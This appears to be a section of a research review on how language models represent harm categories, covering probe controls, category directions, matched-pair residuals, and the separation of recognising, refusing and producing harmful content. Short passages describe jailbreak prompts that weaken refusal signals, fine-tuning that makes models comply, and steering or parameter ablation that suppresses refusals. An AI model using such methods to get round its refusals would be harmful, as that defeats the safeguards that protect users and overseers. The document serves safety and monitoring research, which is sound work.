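### Controls that make a probe convincing

The most informative control is a set of matched pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest and as little as possible otherwise. For a policy category, one text in each pair should break the rule and the other should not. A probe for hate speech, for example, might have to distinguish a post that uses a slur as an insult from one that quotes the same insult to condemn it. Researchers also have to vary the sentence form within both groups, or the pairs will introduce a new shortcut, as the paraphrased prompts did for Olmo.

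A convincing test also needs several whole datasets that the probe hasn't trained on. Fomin trained probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, overall AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on the left-out ones. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, so testing on AdvBench alone would have greatly overstated how well it generalizes. Fomin also tried to remove the shortcut afterwards by deleting the directions that best identified each dataset. This slightly reduced accuracy, apparently because those directions overlap with the ones that carry information about harm.

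The third control is a classifier that sees only the words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internals only if it beats both a text-only classifier and a rule that always guesses the most common label. With AUROC as the measure, always giving the same answer scores 0.5, so what the probe adds is

$$\text{added} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \max(\text{AUROC}_{\text{text}},\ 0.5)$$

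Tsatsos's Llama probe outperforms a text classifier by 0.18 on XSTest but by only 0.03 on OR-Bench. A stronger text classifier would shrink these margins, so the comparison depends on how good a classifier the researcher chooses.

Even if a probe beats a word counter, that doesn't prove the model learned the distinction in training, because an untrained model's activations can also carry word order and other features that a word counter ignores. The last control is therefore to fit the same kind of probe to a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this is a better baseline than random guessing because it separates what the model computes from what was already in its input. In one of its experiments, a model's layers were given random weights but its trained word vectors were kept. A probe for spatial information still explained about 38% of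 the variation at the last layer. The probe did clearly better on the fully trained model, but only the difference between the two results is evidence of what the layers had learned.

Researchers rarely apply this control to harm categories. In the Olmo snapshots, a probe for privacy violations had a near-perfect AUROC on the trained model, even after rewriting removed most of the shared vocabulary. But it did about as well on the untrained model, so the score is no evidence that Olmo learned what a privacy violation is.

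## How harm categories are arranged inside a model

If a probe for privacy violations and a probe for hate speech both respond to harm in general, their success isn't evidence for the policy's distinction between the two categories. Researchers check this by comparing the categories' directions in the model's activations. If the directions are all nearly the same, the model represents fraudulent and hateful requests as the same kind of harm on different topics. If they are at right angles, the model may represent several kinds of harm separately.

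### Fifty-five probes, nearly one direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each CatQA subcategory, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to tell the ten questions in its subcategory from ten ordinary Alpaca instructions, which were the same for all 55 probes. The probes read the output of the model's attention mechanism, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Their accuracy on held-out data averaged about 90% and varied little between subcategories.

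A linear probe's weights form a vector, which can serve as the subcategory's direction. To find out how many dimensions the 55 vectors take up, the researchers used singular value decomposition. This method finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The square of the singular value σ_k is the amount that the kth direction accounts for. The effective rank K is the smallest whole number for which

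$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2)$$

K is the smallest number of directions that together account for 95% (τ = 0.95) of what Shah and colleagues call the total variance of the 55 vectors (n = 55). If the vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other, K would be 53. K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. The result was similar in a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, although a single direction accounted for less of the total.

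An effective rank of 1 at this threshold means that the probes are very similar. If the vectors have equal length and every pair has the same cosine similarity c, the main direction accounts for (1 + 54c)/55 of the total, so c has to be about 0.95 to reach 95%. The probes for racial hate and tax planning, for example, would then be about 18° apart.

Shah and colleagues ran the probes on text from a collection of toxic and ordinary web sentences and listed the ten highest-scoring words for some of the probes. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". The top words for racial hate included "quantify", "wants" and "better".

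To see whether the probes follow CatQA's 11 groups of subcategories, the researchers ran k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors into the same cluster, and compared the clusters with the taxonomy using the adjusted Rand index. The index counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together, and corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - E}{M - E}$$

T is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, and E is the value of T expected by chance. M is the number of pairs together in a single grouping, averaged over the two groupings. The index is 1 if the groupings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

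Suppose a taxonomy has a hate group (racial hate, religious intolerance, gender-based violence) and a fraud group (phishing, scamming, counterfeiting), but an algorithm puts gender-based violence in the fraud group. The six items make 15 pairs. The taxonomy groups 6 of these pairs together and the algorithm groups 7, with 4 pairs in common. E, the number of common pairs expected by chance, is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, and M, the average of 6 and 7, is 6.5. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32.

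The index for the 55 probes averaged about 0.0003 across layers, and its highest value in any layer was 0.072. The clusters of probes therefore match CatQA's groups no better than random clusters would.

This is too low to be believable as a description of the model. Retirement planning, tax planning and debt management are in the same CatQA group and share much of their vocabulary, so even a program that only counted words would probably put some of them together. Llama can certainly tell tax planning from racial hate. More likely, the probes' common component is much larger than everything else in them, and what remains depends on which ten questions were used. CatQA's groups are also uneven. "Illegal activity" contains drugs, human trafficking and cybercrime, which a sensible clustering by topic might well separate.

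Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still about 87% accurate, which the researchers take as a sign that each subcategory has a more complex representation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea of a single direction, because each probe had to separate only 20 prompts using 4,096 numbers, so many different directions would have worked. For example, after the researchers removed a direction that mostly tracked the questions' vocabulary, the new probe could have used the questions' phrasing.

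### The effect of a shared comparison set

The similarity between the probes could also come from the ten Alpaca instructions they shared as harmless examples. Each probe's direction runs from the harmless examples to the harmful ones. If every direction starts from the same distant point, they will all look alike, even if the harmful examples have nothing in common.

Suppose the average activations for the subcategories, u_1 to u_55, have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. The average for the harmless prompts, s, is at right angles to all of them and has length L. The direction for subcategory i is then d_i = u_i − s. Since u_i · u_j and u_i · s are both zero, the dot product of any two directions is L², and each direction has squared length 1 + L². Therefore

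$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{L^2}{1 + L^2}$$

Every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.9 when L = 3 and 0.5 when L = 1. The table also gives the effective rank for 55 such directions.

| Length of harmless average (L) | Cosine between any two directions | Share of total along the main direction | Effective rank at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 53 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% | 50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 90% | 28 |
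| 5 | 0.96 | 96% | 1 |

In the last row, 55 completely unrelated subcategories have an effective rank of 1. The rank also depends heavily on the threshold. With L = 3, it is 28 at a 95% threshold but would be 1 at 90%, because one direction accounts for slightly more than 90% of the total and each of the others adds about 0.2%.

A trained probe is related to a difference of means, though not identical to it. If a probe starts with all its weights at zero and is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, its first training step is along the difference of means. The CatQA questions may also resemble each other in ways unrelated to harm, such as being phrased as questions, which would add to the similarity. Shah and colleagues' result is what one would expect if the model had a shared harm direction, but one might also get it without such a direction.

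The choice of comparison sentences can change how similar two directions appear. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) measured this effect in 25 open models, though for pain rather than harm categories. The researchers built a pain direction by subtracting the average activation for a mix of control sentences, including some about fear and other negative emotions, from the average for sentences about pain. Its cosine similarity with a fear direction, built using neutral sentences as the comparison, was only 0.12. When they kept the same pain and fear sentences but used neutral sentences as the comparison for both, the similarity rose to 0.58. The same change raised the similarity between pain and negative emotion from 0.21 to 0.77, and between pain directions from two differently worded datasets from 0.60 to 0.92.

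A shared neutral baseline makes directions more alike, while subtracting fear from pain makes pain look less like fear, so neither set of figures is the correct one. A statement that two categories are "80% similar" inside a model therefore means little without a description of the comparison texts.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare two categories directly, without the harmless texts. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, did this with two kinds of prompt that Gemma-2-9B-IT declines: requests for help with things like weapons, and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) was. Measured against the same ordinary questions, the two directions were about 75° apart. A classifier trained only on these two kinds of prompt separated them with 100% accuracy on held-out prompts. The ordinary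 questions, which were left out of training, fell almost exactly halfway between the two.

So Gemma represents these prompts differently. But the classifier had only ten prompts of each kind, and a request to make a weapon shares so few words with a question about a system prompt that counting words might have been enough to separate them. The same test would almost certainly succeed on racial hate and employment scams, but it would show only that the model can tell the two topics apart, not that it treats them as different kinds of harm.

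A direction can stay almost the same when researchers recompute it from new prompts and still depend mostly on how they phrased those prompts, so this stability doesn't settle whether the direction represents a harm category. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions from resampled prompts in one category usually had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and that the similarity between categories was lower. But prompts in the same category often come from the same dataset and share its style, which may explain some of the similarity. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines directions that separate prompts framed as tests from prompts framed as real use. Two directions from different halves of the material had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the framing text was the same, but only 0.37 when it was different.

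### Matched pairs and category residuals

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, gave each category its own harmless prompts, matched to the harmful ones in topic and sentence form. For example, a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors is paired with one about growing tomatoes, and a request for a virus that deletes files is paired with one for a tool that backs them up. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of the 11 main CatQA categories and another 100 pooled from all of them. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

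For each set of pairs, they computed a difference of means at the last token of the user's request. The pooled set gives the general harm direction g, and each category's set gives that category's direction v_c. They then subtracted the part of v_c that lies along g to get the category residual. For example, if g is (4, 0) and v_c is (3, 2), the part along g is (3, 0) and the residual is (0, 2).

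Park and colleagues then tested whether this residual is still related to harm. They told a model that a user wanted to do something harmless, taken from the Alpaca dataset, and asked whether the request could cause harm. Normally the model should answer no. They added the residual to the model's activations while it read the request, and counted how often the answer changed to yes. If the hate residual represented only the topic of ethnic groups, for example, adding it should make the request seem to be about ethnic groups, but not harmful.

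| Effect on the model's judgement of harm | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest in all three models | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller increase | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or close to none | Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of harmless requests that the model classified as harmful by 60.6 percentage points, while the illegal activity residual raised it by 5.1 points. The residuals could also cause refusals, but their effect on refusals often differed in size from their effect on harm classification, because models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately.

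The three models ranked the categories in much the same order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. Only the order can be compared across models, because the researchers had to push Qwen more than twice as hard as the others to get much of an effect.

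This is better evidence for distinct categories than the 55 probes. Each category has its own harmless prompts, so a shared comparison set can't explain the result. The five categories with little effect serve as a rough control. All the residuals had the same strength within a model, so if any change of that size made the model classify everything as harmful, the malware and fraud residuals should have done so too.

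Because all residuals are given the same strength, the test measures what a residual does after rescaling, but not how much of the category's direction it makes up. In the example above, the researchers would rescale (0, 2) to a fixed fraction of the length of g. At 0.25, the strength they used for Gemma and Llama, they would add (0, 1). A category direction of (3, 0.1) leaves a residual of only (0, 0.1), but they would rescale that to (0, 1) too. The residual for hate could therefore have a strong effect even if the hate direction is mostly general harm.

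The models refused every harmful malware prompt in the study, so a weak effect for malware is unlikely to mean that they represent malware as harmless. More likely, the general harm direction captures what makes malware harmful, and the residual captures what is left, such as the topic of software. If so, the models have concepts of malware and of harm, but no separate concept of malware-specific harm. The same may be true of fraud.

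The harmful and harmless prompts in each pair aren't perfectly matched either. One hateful prompt asks for a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman, and its partner asks for a post celebrating the group's contributions, so the two differ in tone as well as harm. A pornographic screenplay and a romantic drama also differ in how explicit they are. The difference between using a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund and filing one's own return has less to do with tone. Contempt and sex are easy to recognise from vocabulary, and a model might call a request harmful because it seems contemptuous or explicit. The agreement between the three models doesn't rule this out, because the same kinds of pairs were used for all of them. Park and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the tests on 100 new harmless requests, but that checks the requests they steered on, not the pairs used to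 find the directions.

A residual at right angles to general harm in one layer also doesn't stay separate from it for long. When Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer, activations in later layers usually moved towards the general harm direction, more than when they added random directions at right angles to it. The model seems to convert some of what is specific to hate into general harm as it processes the prompt, so the hate residual may have made requests look harmful through the general direction.

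*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the direction separating posts about self-harm from other posts rotates substantially between the network's early and late layers. In a Gemma model, the signal was spread over more than one direction even within a single layer. A map of harm categories therefore describes only one layer, and a company that monitors a different layer would need another map.

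### How the mix of categories shapes general harm

The general harm direction is an average, so it depends on which categories are included. Most of CatQA's 11 categories concern crime, deception or money, so a direction that weights them equally will lean towards those subjects. Hate and adult content may stand out simply because they are in the minority.

Suppose a model has two unrelated harm directions, (1, 0) for crime and deception and (0, 1) for abusive and sexual content. A taxonomy has nine categories of the first kind and two of the second, so pooling them gives a general direction proportional to (9, 2). After we remove this general direction, a hate category's vector keeps 98% of its length, but a fraud category's keeps only 22%.

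After rescaling to length 1, the hate residual is about (−0.22, 0.98), which is almost entirely hate. The fraud residual is about (0.22, −0.98), which mostly points away from hate and contains little of what makes fraud harmful. Adding the hate residual to a harmless request would make it look harmful, while adding the fraud residual would have very little effect. This resembles what Park and colleagues found, even though the imaginary model treats the two kinds of harm identically. If there were nine hate-like categories and two fraud-like ones, the fraud residual would be the one that still contained harm.

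Even on this account, the model represents more than one kind of harm, so the idea of a single direction would still be wrong. But which categories look special would depend on choices made by the people who wrote the taxonomy. One could test this by pooling the same pairs in different proportions and seeing whether the order of the categories changes.

### The arrangement in Olmo

Pace and colleagues compared directions for seven categories in their snapshots of Olmo 3 7B. In the finished model, the directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons form a fairly tight cluster. Privacy violation is the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination lie in between. The order is similar when the researchers compare each category with a general harm direction pooled from all seven. Violence and non-violent crime are close to it, discrimination is further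 away, hate speech is further still, and privacy is the furthest.

Like the 55 probes, these directions start from Alpaca instructions, which probably makes every pair look more alike than it should. The effect may not be equal across categories, so it can also change their order. In the earlier calculation, every category's average activation had length 1 and the harmless average had length 3, so each pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9. If we increase only the privacy average's length to 3, the privacy direction's similarity to every other direction falls to 0.67. Privacy then looks like an outlier, even though the category averages are all still at right angles to each other.

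Something like this could happen if the privacy prompts were simply more uniform. When prompts vary a lot, their differences cancel out in the average. If most of the privacy prompts asked for someone's address or phone number, for instance, the average would keep more of what those questions have in common.

The snapshots from early in training also suggest that wording explains part of the arrangement. The categories already had a recognisable arrangement before training began, which could only have come from the words and form of the prompts. Training changed this arrangement, mostly in the first 100,000 steps. Later training on example conversations moved the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to general harm. Pace and colleagues leave open whether the remaining distance comes from the dataset, the way annotators labelled it, or the model's own concepts.

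The results for hate speech fit those of Park and colleagues, who also found something in it beyond general harm. But four of the seven Olmo categories concern crime or violence, so here too the general direction leans towards them, which may be why hate speech is far from it. The results agree less on privacy, which was the furthest from general harm in Olmo but whose residual had only a small effect on the other three models' judgements of harm. A category can be far from the general direction because of its topic, for reasons unrelated to harm.

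### Separate topics and lines within a topic

These studies give reasonable support for distinguishing abusive or sexual content from crime and deception, at least in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They give a little support for separating privacy from other crimes, and none for separating economic harm from fraud. Economic harm and fraud had weak residuals in all three of Park and colleagues' models, and their questions already overlapped in CatQA.

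The Nvidia taxonomy deliberately separates hate from harassment, but whether models do the same remains untested. CatQA puts hate, harassment and violence into one category, so studies of its main categories cannot show whether a model separates them. Olmo's separate directions for hate speech and discrimination come closer to testing such a boundary, but both also reflect their shared comparison set and any differences in the wording of their prompts.

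The distance between two categories' averages doesn't show where the boundary between them is. The average hateful post may be far from the average threat, but a post that is partly both lies somewhere between them, and a policy still has to assign it to one category.

Many of the hardest distinctions in a policy are between texts on the same topic, as in the rule on tailored financial advice. A direction that separates posts about ethnic groups from posts about football doesn't separate a racist post from a history lesson about the same group.

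Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared the two kinds of distinction directly. They divided the average distance between texts in different classes by the average distance between texts in the same class, so a ratio of 1 means no visible separation. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI, and BERT-large is a much smaller and older one.

| Classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
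|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hateful and other tweets about the 2020 US election | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Inside the model, hateful and non-hateful tweets on the same subject are almost completely mixed, although even texts from two branches of computer science are clearly separated. Starting each tweet with an instruction to classify the text as hate speech did not separate them any better.

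The last row doesn't show that the models fail to represent hate, because the ratio can miss a difference confined to a few dimensions. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers in each activation. Suppose that hateful and other tweets varied equally in all 2,880 dimensions and their means differed in only one, by four standard deviations. A probe that used that dimension would have an AUROC of about 0.998. Yet the average squared distance between the classes would be only 0.3% greater than within them, because the other 2,879 dimensions would contribute nearly all of the distance. Real activations don't vary equally in every dimension, but a ratio of 1.012 could still hide a distinction that a probe would find easily.

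The labels are also doubtful. One of the tweets in the hate class reads "Worship of dictator trump", which attacks a politician and his supporters but no group that a typical hate speech policy protects. Ponde and colleagues looked only at the final layer, with 100 tweets in each class. Their comparison does show that the subject of a text accounts for much more of the activation than whether the text is hateful, so a probe could easily learn the subject instead.

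Harmful text can also be divided by what each sentence does, rather than by topic. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 56,931 sentences from the written reasoning of four open models this way. Their 16 labels include breaking a harmful task into steps, giving the user an innocent motive, and adding a warning while still providing the harmful content. They report that these categories are separable in the models' activations too, although probes did much worse as the labels became finer. Finding that a model's activations separate the categories in a company's policy therefore doesn't show that the model sorts harm that way by itself. The same activations may support several taxonomies, including some that group together text the policy puts in different categories.

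The matched pairs come closest to testing distinctions within a topic, because both prompts in a pair share a topic. But Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model already refused one prompt and answered the other, which removes the cases where the model and the policy might disagree. For tailored financial advice, one harmful prompt is a request for a plan to put the user's whole savings into one meme stock "for a sure win", and its partner is a question about why diversification reduces risk. The main difference is that the first plan is reckless. But a rule against tailored advice would also forbid a sensible plan for the same savings, and it might allow a reckless tip addressed to nobody in particular.

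## Recognising, refusing and producing harmful content as separate functions

A taxonomy has one entry for hate speech, but companies want models to recognise hate speech, decline requests for it, and ideally be bad at writing it even if someone gets past the refusal. Most of the harm directions described so far come from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Chat models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could track harm, the model's upcoming refusal, or both.

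Researchers often assumed that recognising harmful content and refusing it were the same function. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, takes the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and shows that adding it to the model's activations makes the model refuse harmless instructions. Others then used this "refusal direction" to predict whether a prompt was harmful.

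### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the model's mistakes, in which it accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones. In these cases, unlike the ordinary ones, harmfulness and refusal don't coincide. They checked whether the mistakes resembled the harmful instructions that the model had refused or the harmless ones that it had accepted.

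In a chat prompt, a few formatting tokens follow the user's text. At the last token of the user's text, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, so those for a harmful instruction that the model went on to accept resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, and the activations for the same instruction resembled those for harmless instructions that the model accepted.

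Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions and compared it with the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each one represents. The researchers therefore used the same test as Park and colleagues, asking the model whether a user's wish to make a cake could cause harm and requiring it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged.

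This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect that judgement is weaker, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. When the user wanted to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction seems to push the model towards refusing whatever the question, so the answer about the cake would probably have stayed "No" even if adding the direction had made the model judge the cake slightly dangerous.

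The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. A policy's categories are therefore more likely to match the model's representations at the end of the user's text, where it encodes harm, than those at the end of the full prompt. Judged harm and refusal are still closely related. Park and colleagues ranked category residuals by how much they raised judged harm, then by how much they raised refusal. Within each model, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.94.

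The end of the prompt still carries information about categories. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) measures a refusal score there and also fits linear probes for ten of the AEGIS2.0 categories, using only harmful prompts. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.937, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. But the average was already 0.903 at the first layer, so vocabulary probably accounts for most of the probes' performance. Each probe also only had to separate its category from all the others combined, which is easier than separating hate from harassment.

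A model can represent a prompt as harmful and still comply with it. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to get around refusals weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Even further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A monitor based on this signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of the prompts that had made the model comply, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the two signals, which should make a model more likely to refuse prompts it represents as harmful.

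### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Chatbots also decline requests for reasons unrelated to content policy. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, compares 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six concern safety or content rules, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests that a text model can't fulfil, such as transcribing a recording, or that treat the model as a person with a body. Two contain prompts that are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last contains harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse.

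For each set, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 benign ones, taken at the token just before the model's reply. The table shows the cosine similarities between five of these directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT.

| | Crime | Professional advice | Unsupported requests | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
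| Crime | – | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Professional advice | – | – | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Unsupported requests | – | – | – | 0.63 |

The similarity between any two of the 11 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions formed two clusters. One cluster contained the directions for safety and content rules and for wrongly refused prompts, and the other contained those for missing abilities and missing information. Hate speech and crime had nearly the same direction here, although every policy separates them.

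Ten of the 11 sets share their benign prompts, which makes their directions look more alike, as it did for the CatQA probes. But neither the shared prompts nor the choice of benchmark easily explains why there are two clusters. Five of the sets come from the CoCoNot benchmark, and the direction for its safety prompts is more similar to the one for another benchmark's hate speech prompts (0.88) than to the direction for any other CoCoNot set (0.55 to 0.72).

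Professional advice belongs to the safety cluster, but it is closer to the requests a model can't fulfil than hate speech or crime are. A chatbot can decline to give legal advice because the advice might do harm or because the chatbot isn't a lawyer. A policy that lists legal advice beside hate speech doesn't distinguish these two reasons.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to Gemma's activations while it responded to 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. At full strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse about 90% or more of the harmful prompts and of the benign ones. No direction made it refuse only hate speech or only unclear questions. The researchers compare this shared effect to a single control knob.

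Different directions that push towards refusal should give similar results at full strength, because they all have the same effect once the model refuses everything. At a medium strength, the hate speech direction made Gemma refuse every prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 94% of the harmful prompts and 47% of the benign ones. But weaker steering with the hate speech direction gave a similar balance between harmful and benign refusals, so the directions seem to differ mainly in how much they increase refusal at a given strength.

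A shared refusal component could explain this. Suppose each direction has length 1 and a component of length s along a common refusal direction, and the remaining parts are orthogonal to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of s². A similarity of 0.5 requires s to be about 0.71, so adding any one of the directions at strength 100 would move the activations about 71 units towards refusal.

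But the directions for wrongly refused prompts and for incomplete requests have a similarity of −0.06, so they can't both have such a large common component, yet both cause refusals. There is probably more than one route to refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) concluded the same in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, after finding several directions that affect refusal independently. When Joad and colleagues suppressed Gemma's safety refusals, it still declined 34% to 45% of requests it couldn't fulfil or understand, but at most 15% of those in the safety sets.

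The directions differ more in the kind of refusal they produce. Joad and colleagues asked how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the model replied that it was an AI and not a person, while with the direction for incomplete requests it claimed to be confused. In a larger test on Gemma, the four directions for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and professional advice all produced mostly refusals based on safety or ethics. The stated reason therefore varied much more between the two clusters than between policy categories. In Llama and Qwen, the link between direction and reason was weaker.

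### Shared features and specialised ones

To see why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues examined sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. For each of the 11 sets, they listed the top 1,000 features that are active more often when the model refuses harmful prompts than when it answers benign ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 of the SAE's 16,384 features were on all 11 lists. Other features appeared on only one or a few lists and matched a style or subject, such as short replies that profess confusion, or legal disclaimers. The researchers describe this as a shared core of refusal features with a tail of specialised ones.

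The size of the core is doubtful. Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so there may not be 1,000 that clearly separate refused prompts from answered ones. The rest of each list would then be features that differ little or not at all between the two groups. If the ranking breaks ties by feature number, the same ones would appear on every list.

A second test avoids this problem. Adding the average of the ten highest-ranked features for a set also increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. So the top-ranked features seem to affect refusal, regardless of how many are shared.

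Even the shared features are hard to match to a policy category. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the texts that activated it most. One feature got the label "Commissioned public-harm communications" when the texts came from all the benchmarks, but "Unsupported modality request" when they came only from CoCoNot's requests for things the model can't do.

The researchers checked whether the 11 directions only reflect subject matter. Each set of prompts covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all 11. They also had a language model rewrite prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then computed new directions from these. The direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three directions from other prompts rewritten as safety requests had smaller effects,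 raising safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewrites did not increase the intended kind of refusal. This is partial evidence that the directions track the reason for refusing. Comparing the new directions with the original ones, instead of with the model's ordinary answers, would give stronger evidence.

### Producing harmful content

A model that recognises harm but doesn't refuse must still be able to write the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this ability in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by examining the model's parameters, the learned numbers that stay fixed while it runs. For each parameter, they estimated how much less likely a set of harmful responses would become if that parameter were set to zero. They then set the parameters with the largest estimated effects to zero, except those that also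 mattered for ordinary instructions.

The alteration involved about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The researchers tested the altered models under conditions in which the originals tend to comply with harmful requests. With refusals disabled, scores for harmful content fell by 82% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 95% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 91% in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points. The altered models often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

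Removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size had almost no effect. Trying to remove factual knowledge with the same targeted method damaged other abilities too. Harmful responses therefore seem to depend on parts of the model that are unusually easy to separate from the rest.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harmful content depend on the same parameters. They identified parameters using one category of harm, removed them, and tested the model on another category. They excluded prompts that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the parameters identified from malware responses substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. In nearly all the pairs of categories tested, removing the parameters for one also reduced harm in the other.

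All the responses used to find the parameters comply with requests that chat models learn to refuse. The categories may therefore share parameters that support complying with such requests, whatever makes the requests objectionable, rather than parameters specific to harm.

The effect on financial advice fits this explanation. The researchers generated harmless financial questions using seed prompts from the dataset that introduced CatQA's 11 categories. This table shows how the models answered.

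| Model | Long answers, before and after | Refusals, before and after | Apologies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86% → 12% | 2% → 70% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99% → 93% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 99% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 46% |

Llama stopped answering most of the questions, while the Qwen models often apologised and then answered anyway. The parameters that Orgad and colleagues removed don't seem to match a policy's distinction between acceptable and forbidden advice, since removing them also affected answers to harmless questions. But the altered models had become more cautious in general, and without a comparison with harmless questions on other topics, such as cooking or medicine, we can't tell how much of the change is specific to finance.

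### What survives when harmful responses don't

Orgad and colleagues also asked the altered models whether requests were harmful and why. The models now refused so often that the researchers had to prevent refusals to get answers. Without this step, Qwen2.5-14B would have declined 91% of the questions about whether a request was harmful. The researchers prevented refusals in the tests both before and after removing the parameters.

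| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-14B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of responses (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The models could hardly produce harmful content any more, but they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. The researchers conclude that producing harmful content is separate from understanding it. That is fair for clear cases of harm, but recognition became less accurate close to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, where a policy has to be precise. The harmless requests in this test were counterparts of the harmful ones, and the share that Llama wrongly flagged rose from 2% to about a third.

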